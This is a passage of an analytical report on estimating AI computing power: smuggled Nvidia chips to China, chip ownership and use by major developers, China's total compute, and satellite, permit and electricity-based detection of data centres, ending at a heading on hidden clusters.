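C4ADS used shipping data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. An earlier search by AEOW/INPACT (2025) found six shipments worth $642,060. Unlike national totals, records of single shipments can show what was shipped and which companies sent and received it.

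A few large entries may account for much of the value. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that one Hong Kong importer handled $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025. If the $13.4 million total includes all of those chips, that day accounts for about two thirds of it. Some valuable shipments also had suspiciously round import values and no recorded weight or freight cost. These may be signs of false paperwork, but they also make the recorded values less reliable. Some of the traffic could also be innocent, since companies in Vietnam test chips for others.

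C4ADS says that its figures almost certainly understate the trade. Its figure of $13.4 million is about 0.4% of Malaysia's $3.2 billion in missing exports, which supports this. The shipping search is therefore better evidence about routes and companies than about quantities.

### Estimating the total

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a study that attempted to estimate the total number of smuggled chips from known cases. It used two methods, one starting with chips that left the legitimate supply chain and the other with chips on sale in China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so both methods estimate the same quantity.

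The diversion half adds up allegations from indictments and the press, which come to about 282,000 H100e. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000, together almost 90% of the total. Epoch AI treats the two cases as separate because Company-1 and Megaspeed appear to be different firms. It then allows for chips that never arrived and allegations that are false, counting between half and all of the $2.5 billion for Supermicro and between zero and 50,000 chips for Megaspeed. It applies a general discount of about 20% to the remainder for inaccurate reporting, then divides by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light.

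A simple calculation shows how much this last step matters. Taking the middle of the range for Supermicro and Megaspeed and the full amount for all other cases gives about 191,000 H100e. The reporting discount reduces this to 153,000. The total then depends on the detection rate:

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

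Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this half, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate from 80% to 10% covers nearly all of that interval. Epoch AI's main text gives a plausible range of 10% to 80% for the rate, while one of the notes gives 10% to 60%. Both put the median at about 25%.

No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its central value on research into tax evasion, where about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, where 33% is. It considers these closer comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud. It also expects a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier deals. Both points seem reasonable, but using a single rate for schemes of every size is harder to defend. For cases as large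 as Supermicro, a 25% rate implies about three undiscovered schemes of similar size for each known one, and each would have needed tens of thousands of chips from a few server makers. If investigators find half of the large schemes and a tenth of the small ones, the same simple calculation gives about 500,000 H100e.

With the detection rate fixed at 25%, the model also adds four smuggled chips to its estimate for every one discovered. But each discovery is some evidence that investigators find more than 25% of smuggled chips, which should lower the estimate.

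The resale half of the estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the chips each sells in a year, following the CNAS model. It allows for much larger dealers in the months after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, because the Financial Times had found one that reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips. It then adds chips that bypass dealers, assuming that dealers handle about 82% of the total. The median is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

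Epoch AI combines the two halves of its model by repeatedly drawing one value from each and taking a weighted average, with more weight on diversion. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. With more than half the weight on diversion, a weighted average of the two medians would be below 615,000. The combined median is higher partly because both distributions have a long upper tail, and averaging a moderate draw with a very large one gives a large result. Some of the increase to 660,000 therefore comes from how the model combines its halves rather than from evidence of more smuggling.

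### Are the two halves independent?

Averaging also narrows the interval, but only to the extent that the errors in the two halves are unrelated, so that an overestimate in one can partly offset an underestimate in the other. If both halves are always too high or too low together, nothing cancels, and the interval would then be about 200,000 to 1.9 million, assuming 60% of the weight is on diversion.

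The diversion and resale halves share some evidence. Five cases appear in both, though they amount to only about 9,000 H100e. There may be a larger overlap between the Supermicro case and the $1 billion of sales the Financial Times found, since both include the spring of 2025 and the newspaper often came across Supermicro servers. Every smuggled chip should appear at both stages, so this overlap isn't an error in itself. Shared assumptions are more of a problem. Epoch AI believes that most chips go through dealers partly because all the known diversion cases involved middlemen, so the resale half relies on evidence from the diversion half. Both halves also depend on what journalists choose to investigate and on guesses about how many of the chips are Blackwells.

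Still, the two halves of the estimate differ in their largest uncertainties. One depends on how much smuggling investigators miss and the other on how much an average dealer sells, so an error in the first need not come with an error in the second. The halves are best treated as partly independent, and the true interval is probably somewhat wider than the published one. The agreement between 530,000 and 700,000 only weakly supports either figure, because the top of each interval is about nine or ten times its bottom. Other published totals add little support. The newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale half uses much of the same model.

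Investigators could use serial numbers to measure the detection rate for smuggled chips instead of borrowing one from tax evasion. If they recorded the serial numbers of 2,000 smuggled chips on sale in China and found that 500 already appeared in known diversion cases, the detection rate would be about 25%. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and counting the marked ones in a later catch. The chip estimate would be misleading if chips from known cases were unusually easy to find on the market, or if dealers removed the serial numbers.

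Customs data already allow a rougher check that doesn't require a detection rate. If the missing $3.2 billion of Malaysian exports consisted of the same mix of chips as the Supermicro orders, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e. Supermicro's servers reportedly went through Thailand, so they may be largely separate from the Malaysian gap. Adding between half and all of them to the Malaysian estimate gives 250,000 to 320,000 H100e, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range. This total would be too high if the Malaysian figures include ordinary servers, and too low if chips were also smuggled by other routes.

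## Sales figures and company filings: who owns the chips and who uses them

Most AI chips reach their owners through ordinary sales, which leave evidence in company accounts. Epoch AI has used these accounts and other disclosures to build three datasets, covering how many chips the makers have sold, who owns them and who uses them. The owners dataset starts from the sales dataset, and much of the users dataset draws on the other two, so an error in the sales figures affects all three.

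### From revenue to chips

Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue into networking and compute. Compute, which is mostly chips and servers, brought in $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) splits this revenue between chip models, mainly using what Nvidia's executives say when they announce results, then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price to estimate how many were sold.

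The H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, is the simplest case because its revenue is known. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in spring 2025, and the central estimate of the price is $11,400:

$4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 = about 404,000 chips

The price of an H20 could have been from $10,000 to $13,000, which gives between 354,000 and 460,000 chips. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak arithmetic speed, so the central estimate equals about 60,000 H100e. For most other chip models, revenue is estimated as well as price, which adds a second source of error.

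Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells outside China, which provides a check on the model of You and colleagues. The model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Counting each Blackwell as 2.5 H100e, its total is about 850,000 H100e too low, though the gap would be smaller if many of the Blackwells it missed were cheaper, less powerful versions.

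The close match for Hoppers is also less impressive than it looks. When You and colleagues fixed a bug that had made their prices too high, their Hopper count rose above Huang's figure. They then raised their price assumptions to bring the count back down.

Estimates for Google's TPUs require more guesswork. Broadcom, which supplies them, had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Roughly 65% of that came from custom chips, and Google probably accounted for 90% of the custom chip revenue, or about $12 billion. You et al. estimate the price of each TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the estimated cost of making it. At a 60% margin, for example, a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500.

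They also have to guess which generations of TPU Google was buying. In January 2026 they revised their assumptions, mainly to reflect faster switches to newer models. This raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5%, but their estimated computing power by 36%.

### Dividing the chips among owners

Nvidia's direct customers are often server makers, so its list of large customers doesn't show who ends up with the chips. Its executives say large cloud companies account for about half of data-centre revenue, and analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much each company buys. Epoch AI reconciles these sources and attributes about 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% to Oracle.

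Buyers' financial accounts help correct these shares. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11% in 2024. If it had stayed the same in 2025, the proportion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen, even though Meta was spending much more on AI. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share for 2025.

Large customers also get discounts, so they receive more chips per dollar. If the hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, then:

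hyperscaler's chips per dollar ÷ average chips per dollar = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If half of all chips are sold at a 10% discount (h = 50%, d = 10%), a buyer who gets the discount receives about 1.06 times as many chips as its share of revenue implies. If Nvidia sold a million chips and Microsoft accounted for 21% of its revenue, Microsoft would have bought 210,000 chips at the average price, or about 222,000 with the discount. That correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the 21% figure.

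Epoch AI uses this method to estimate that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranks Google first, with about 5 million H100e. Almost 4 million of that is TPUs (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). Google would rank below Meta if only Nvidia chips were counted. Chinese companies' official purchases make up just over 5% of the world total.

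### The unassigned remainder

SpaceX's AI company, xAI, owned about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and CoreWeave owned about 850,000. Roughly 3.4 million H100e, or 17% of the world total of 20 million, fall into a category called "Other", which is what remains after subtracting these two companies, the hyperscalers and the official Chinese purchases. Most of this category is Nvidia hardware.

Dozens of smaller neoclouds may own the majority of this remainder, according to Epoch AI. The rest includes chips held by companies that buy their own servers, by research laboratories, and by projects that governments outside the United States promote but companies mostly own. Smuggled chips are probably also part of the remainder, since Epoch AI assumes that they didn't pass through Nvidia's largest customers. It estimates that they total between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e, so they could make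 up between a tenth and almost half of the remainder.

In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in its "Other" category. It had listed Oracle's Nvidia chips under Oracle without fully removing them from "Other", so about 1 million H100e were counted twice. The correction lowered "Other" by around a fifth and the world total by about 5%, which raised the hyperscalers' share even though their own chip count hadn't changed. Epoch AI had earlier put that share at about two thirds. If the hyperscalers held 14.2 million H100e, their share rose from 68% of the original 21 million to 71% of the corrected 20 million.

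Ordinary estimation errors can distort the remainder as much as a bug can. The hyperscalers own about 60% of Nvidia's total computing power of some 13 million H100e. If their true share were 55%, the remainder would grow by 650,000 H100e, or about a fifth. Nvidia's statements, which use phrases such as "approximately 50%", are too vague to rule that out. A hidden project of 100,000 H100e, the size used in the earlier rental price example, would be only 3% of the remainder.

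### Who uses the chips

At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the developers Crusoe and Blue Owl own or part-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys the computing hardware, and OpenAI uses it. A dataset of owners credits those chips to Oracle. OpenAI doesn't appear in it at all, even though it was probably the largest user among AI developers at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives these estimates for December 2025:

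| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity disclosed by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the laboratory's share |
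| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Size of SpaceX's data centres |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI, 635,000. The medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but installation takes time, and Epoch AI estimates only 12 to 16 million were running. The five developers therefore used between 38% and 51% of the working total. Much of the rest served advertising systems, smaller AI companies and other cloud customers.

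#### Turning power into chips

OpenAI has disclosed its capacity only as electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting these figures into a number of chips requires knowing how much power each chip draws in a data centre.

CoreWeave's filings offer a useful calibration because they give both numbers. During 2024 the company added 197,000 chips, nearly all of them Hoppers, and 290 megawatts of capacity:

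290 million watts ÷ 197,000 chips = 1,472 watts per chip

Running a Hopper chip takes about twice the 700 watts that the chip itself uses, because the rest of the server and the network also need electricity. A megawatt can therefore run about 680 Hoppers. It can run only about 480 of Nvidia's newer GB200s, but each counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e), for a total of about 1,210 H100e.

The estimate for OpenAI thus depends on its mix of old and new chips, which it doesn't publish. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales shortly before, since OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips and rents them for several years. That gives about three Hoppers for every two Blackwells, or 945 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,900 megawatts gives 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model, which also includes some older chips, gives 1.74 million.

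The 1.9 gigawatts may also cover the whole building, including its cooling, rather than only the computing equipment. Epoch AI gives this a 10% chance. In that case, if cooling and other overheads added 30%, the result of the simple calculation would fall to about 1.4 million H100e.

OpenAI's cloud bill gives a second way to estimate its computing power. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which Epoch AI converts, using rental prices, into 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year. This is very close to the estimate from the power method. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e, about a third more than the power method's 384,000, so some of the agreement for 2025 may be luck.

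#### Weaker evidence for the others

The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's power. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, but the two companies' cloud bills suggest an even lower figure. Anthropic's reported bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, only 42% of OpenAI's. If both companies had paid the same price per H100e and grown at the same pace, that bill would imply about 730,000 H100e, which is below the published interval.

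Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year and paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. That seems plausible. Two Amazon campuses built largely for Anthropic held 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owned. It assumes that 69% of them were running and that DeepMind's research and models used 46% of those, which gives 1.58 million. The 46% is based partly on firm evidence, a statement by Alphabet's finance chief that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. The rest is Epoch AI's assumption that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half, mostly by running Gemini for businesses, and 57% of the other half.

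Meta's split of computing power between its AI laboratory and the systems that choose posts and advertisements is similarly uncertain, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate "pretty rough". The intervals for Meta and DeepMind therefore depend heavily on judgement, and the evidence isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more computing power.

The ranking also depends on what counts as use. Epoch AI's total for OpenAI leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise that total by up to 25%. Epoch AI does include the equivalent chips for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for them. Treating both companies the same way could widen OpenAI's lead.

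### When owners rent to their rivals

SpaceX had around 1.4 million H100e in its two Colossus data centres near Memphis in mid-2026. Its deal with Anthropic covers all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October for $920 million a month. Epoch AI presumes that these are Blackwells, which would make them another 280,000 H100e.

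After these deals, SpaceX would have at most about 840,000 H100e of its mid-2026 fleet left for its own models. Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 and a smaller deal with the start-up Reflection AI reduce that further, though SpaceX is also adding chips. A list of chips by owner would still show all 1.4 million H100e under SpaceX.

Reselling between cloud companies makes users harder to trace. One unnamed customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Microsoft resells neocloud capacity to its own customers. Even a complete list of CoreWeave's customers would not show which developers ran their models on the capacity this customer rented.

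### What company filings add

Filings occasionally reveal a user without naming it. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia said that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI uses that phrase to describe itself.

Company filings can also show that a contract has only partly begun. Meta signed a $14.2 billion deal with CoreWeave in 2025, worth about $2.3 billion a year at the full rate. CoreWeave's report for the first quarter of 2026 listed two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, that accounted for 45% and 20% of its $2 billion revenue, and no others above 10%. Epoch AI points out that Meta therefore paid at most $200 million that quarter, about a third of the full rate.

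The commitments in Anthropic's share prospectus are far larger. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that a confidential version listed at least $518 billion of spending with six partners over a decade:

| Partner | Planned spending |
|---|---|
| Broadcom-related equipment leases | $161.2 billion |
| Google | $111.1 billion |
| Amazon | $110 billion |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion |
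| Microsoft | $31.4 billion |
| AMD | More than $20 billion |

Anthropic must pay about 80% of the total whether or not it uses the capacity, but the xAI contracts are largely cancellable with 90 days' notice.

The published total for Anthropic's computing commitments kept changing. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* gives $542 to $567 billion, based on Fortune's reading of a later prospectus. MarketWatch then calculated up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* says this sum includes potential spending on different terms, and that Anthropic's own total was blacked out in the public filing of 26 October. An updated prospectus later gave $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

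None of these sums measures computing power that Anthropic already has. The company spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace $895.4 billion would last 40 years. Some of the capacity should become available only between 2028 and 2031. Under a $63 billion deal from October, a new company financed by banks and the investment firm Blackstone will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Neither Google nor Anthropic will own the chips, so Epoch AI's practice of assigning every TPU to Google, which worked through 2025, will stop working once the new company buys them.

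Payments are also a poor guide to the number of chips. Google's deal with SpaceX covers 110,000 chips at $920 million a month, or about $11.50 per chip-hour. An analyst who knew only the payment and assumed $3 per chip-hour, the rate Epoch AI uses for CoreWeave's Blackwells in 2025, would infer 420,000 chips.

Past spending is better evidence of current use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use. Outsiders could not have learned this from chip sales or satellite images. But the filing doesn't give the company's computing capacity in gigawatts or its mix of chips, so estimating the number of chips from the spending requires assuming a price. The $5.6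 billion spent in the second quarter would pay for about 1.7 million H100e for the quarter at $1.50 an hour each, or 850,000 at $3.

### Two counts of China's computing power

Chinese companies publish less than American ones, and the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to get around this by estimating the country's computing power from two directions. The authors of the two articles compared results only after finishing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the supply:

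| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The article puts the total at about 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, although its companion cites the result as 2.7 million. The total is well over twice the roughly 1 million H100e, or 5% of world computing power, that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners. Most of the difference arises because Epoch AI's figure leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei.

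Rented chips are the largest item and one of the least certain. ChinaTalk started with known projects, such as a large cluster in Malaysia that Oracle runs for ByteDance, and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. It asked all four major American cloud providers how much of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

The second article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimates how much computing China's AI services need. It estimates that running models takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100e in constant use, or 431,000 H100e assuming that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time. For training, it estimates 298 million H100e-hours a year, partly by scaling up the figure that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for one model. If training chips work for four months a year at 80% utilisation, that takes another 128,000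 H100e, bringing the total to about 558,000.

The last step multiplies this number by five. The article assumes that only 20% of all China's chips are working at any moment, and so:

558,000 ÷ 20% = 2.8 million H100e

Assuming 10% instead of 20% gives 5.6 million, and assuming 30% gives 1.9 million. The evidence about chatbots, companies and training runs therefore supports about half a million, and the rest of the estimate comes from the 20% assumption.

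The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that sit idle between requests and between training runs. If 20% is the share of chips working at a given moment, as the article defines it, then the calculation should divide the number of working chips by 20%. That number is 237,000 for running models plus an average of 34,000 for training, or 271,000, which gives a total of only 1.4 million H100e. The original result would make sense if 20% meant the share of chips in service, but that would leave four out of five Chinese chips in transit, in storage or otherwise out of service. This is hard to believe when the same companies were also renting a million H100e abroad.

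The two articles may also measure different things. The demand article describes its estimate as China's stock of chips, while chips owned by foreign companies make up more than a third of the supply estimate. Without those, the supply total is 1.8 million.

The closeness of the two estimates, 2.7 and 2.8 million H100e, is therefore mostly a coincidence. Their ranges overlap, which makes a total as high as 10 million or as low as 200,000 unlikely, and ChinaTalk expects to be right only to within an order of magnitude. The supply estimate is more useful because it has separate parts that better records could correct. Cloud providers' customer records would help most, since they could replace the guess about rented chips.

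## Satellite images, permits and electricity use

Researchers can often locate a large AI data centre and estimate its computing power from outside, because it needs a substation, rows of cooling fans and usually a pollution permit. This helps when sales records show who bought chips but not where the chips went.

### Finding a site

Epoch AI keeps a public catalogue of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, the search usually starts with news reports, company announcements and other databases, and satellite images come later. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

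From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse, but it has cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the walls, a row of backup generators, and a substation. A large building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. According to the same report, satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres and much better for following construction at a known site.

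Permits provide details that satellite images can't. Backup generators burn diesel, so American operators normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their capacity. Operators often install enough backup power to cover the site's peak load, though the largest AI sites increasingly have much less.

Permits and announcements may not match what a company builds. In Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data centre, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. That month, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

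### From cooling fans to H100e

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how many a building can run. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, measures their fans, and estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates:

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)

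IT power is the amount of power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gives it a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. For companies like Google, Epoch AI assumes that the whole building draws at most 1.2 times its IT power, and the cooling overhead is somewhere between 1 and that figure. If it is 1.1:

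210.5 ÷ 1.1 = 191 megawatts of IT power

Suppose the building holds only TPUv7s. An entry for another site in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* implies that a TPUv7 draws about 960 watts by itself. Multiplying by Epoch AI's server and network overhead of 1.74 gives 1,670 watts per chip:

191 million watts ÷ 1,670 watts = about 114,000 chips

At 2.33 H100e each, that is about 266,000 H100e. But the same 191 megawatts would run only about 130,000 H100s at 1,472 watts each, the average from CoreWeave's filings. The image and the permit give nearly the same figure for cooling, but a different assumption about the chips can still halve the estimate of computing power. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site holds, it assumes they are the models the owner was acquiring about three months before the site opened.

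The cooling estimate isn't always as accurate as it was in Omaha. Based on product specifications, the true capacity could be as much as twice the estimate or as little as half of it. Where Epoch AI had other figures for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures, but it had tuned the model on those cases. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one type of cooler for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, this mistake led to an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

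SpaceX's own numbers provide a check on outside estimates of power capacity at its Colossus 2 data center. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the cooling equipment in June 2026 could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the power supply about 900. SpaceX's share prospectus implies 946 megawatts once Epoch AI adds 14% for equipment outside the servers. The cooling estimate was about 10% below the prospectus-based figure, but Epoch AI had the prospectus when it settled on its final figure.

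### What electricity records add

Electricity meters measure actual use, while cooling equipment shows only capacity. Epoch AI says a data centre's average power use is typically 60% to 80% of its capacity, so one that averages 100 megawatts probably has a capacity of 125 to 167 megawatts.

Data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, but so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing AI treaties, cites 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. An investigator would also need the utility's cooperation, which a foreign government could block.

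Some sites generate much of their own electricity, so the local utility's records could badly understate how much they use. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* describes Envision's Galaxy campus in Inner Mongolia, where the company wants its own wind farms to supply more than 60% of the power for the first two phases. SemiAnalysis visited in September 2026 and found 120 megawatts built. Epoch AI estimates 118 megawatts, though its estimate may have drawn on that visit.

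### How much the catalogue covers

The catalogue covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, when it had just over a dozen sites. TechSpot mistakenly reported 15% as the share the catalogue missed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a share of 44% for September 2026, when the catalogue had 86 sites. By 3 December it had 99 sites and an estimated share of 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

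Koopmanschap and Barten still used the 15% figure in July 2026 and described it as a share of "20.2 million frontier AI chips". The 20.2 million is almost certainly in H100 equivalents (H100e). It comes from Epoch AI's ownership data, where the unassigned remainder of about 3.4 million H100e matches the paper's 3.36 million chips with "other owners". The unit matters because a million H100e could be only 400,000 Blackwells.

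Sites outside the catalogue aren't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI puts the largest ones first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024.

### Huawei's data centre in Horinger

In November 2026, Epoch AI published *Huawei Horinger*, a study of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Huawei had announced the site, so the researchers only had to work out its size and which buildings were running. The study follows the construction from cleared land in October 2023. Coloured smears on a building's cooling fans were one sign that it was running. A satellite camera can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each. Cars parked outside and water vapour above the cooling towers were other signs. By August 2026, three buildings were in use.

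Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that four buildings at Horinger have dense cooling, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the three buildings in operation have 170 megawatts of IT power. It assumes that only about 76% of their racks are occupied, the rate reported for the wider Horinger development zone. It infers from Huawei's chip sales that the three buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together, these chips provide 81,000 H100 equivalents of computing power, or 7% of the 1.11 million at Colossus 2. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%.

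When the study compared them, Horinger had 18% of Colossus 2's IT power but only 7% of its computing power. Horinger's chips perform about 40% as many operations per watt as Colossus 2's, so comparing megawatts alone would have made Huawei look much stronger than it was.

The substation's reported capacity gives the power estimate some support. Epoch AI expects 216 megawatts once the fourth building opens. Adding its usual 40% for cooling and other overheads brings the total to about 302 megawatts, close to the 304 that Xataka reports for the substation. The occupancy rate is less certain, because a zone-wide average may not apply to Huawei's buildings. If every rack were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100e, or 10% of Colossus 2's original figure.

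The type of chip is the largest uncertainty. Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's data centre in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e on the day it published the Horinger study, because it had replaced most of the 910Cs in the estimate with other chips, including Nvidia's weak H20. Its power estimate hardly changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. If Horinger had as much computing power per megawatt as in the new Wuhu estimate, it would have 46,000 H100e, or 4% of Colossus 2. If it secretly held Blackwells, it would have about 200,000, or 18%. Images of the roof can't distinguish these cases, but they do establish that Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2.

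Official figures leave the zone's computing capacity uncertain. El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026) cites 146,000 petaflops of AI computing power for the whole zone, which has 62 data-centre projects at various stages. If these are 8-bit operations, the zone has about 74,000 H100e, less than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone. If they are 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half the speed, the total is about 148,000. The 16-bit reading is more plausible, but the article doesn't specify the format.

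Images show even less about who uses a site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger data centre in the same region, with about 123,000 H100e. In October, Epoch AI changed the listed owner of the site's chips from VNET, the operator, to ByteDance, and marked the change as speculative.

### The 10-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that detecting data centres becomes unreliable below about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100e. A 10-megawatt data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a building with one stands out. At 1 megawatt, the chillers look like those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100 kilowatts, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

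There is little direct evidence for this limit. Joshua Clymer's program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below. Those four drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

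Detection could also fail above 10 megawatts. Recognising a data centre in a chosen image is easier than finding one in a whole country. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings, inspectors would have 10,000 false alarms to check. Amazon's standard data centres can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. At 500 watts each, 20,000 chips would draw 10 megawatts. Epoch AI warns that its catalogue may miss many sites below 100 megawatts.

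The conversion to 10,000 H100e also depends on the chips. Ten megawatts of IT power can run from 4,800 H100e, using the Huawei chips at Horinger, to 12,100 H100e, using GB200s. Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold annual improvement in performance per watt. If that continued for three years, a 10-megawatt building could hold about four times as much computing power.

Koopmanschap and Barten think active concealment could hide sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they consider this difficult at the upper end. Even 10,000 H100s would matter for a treaty, since they could reach the EU's threshold for training compute in about two weeks.

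### How large could a hidden cluster be?

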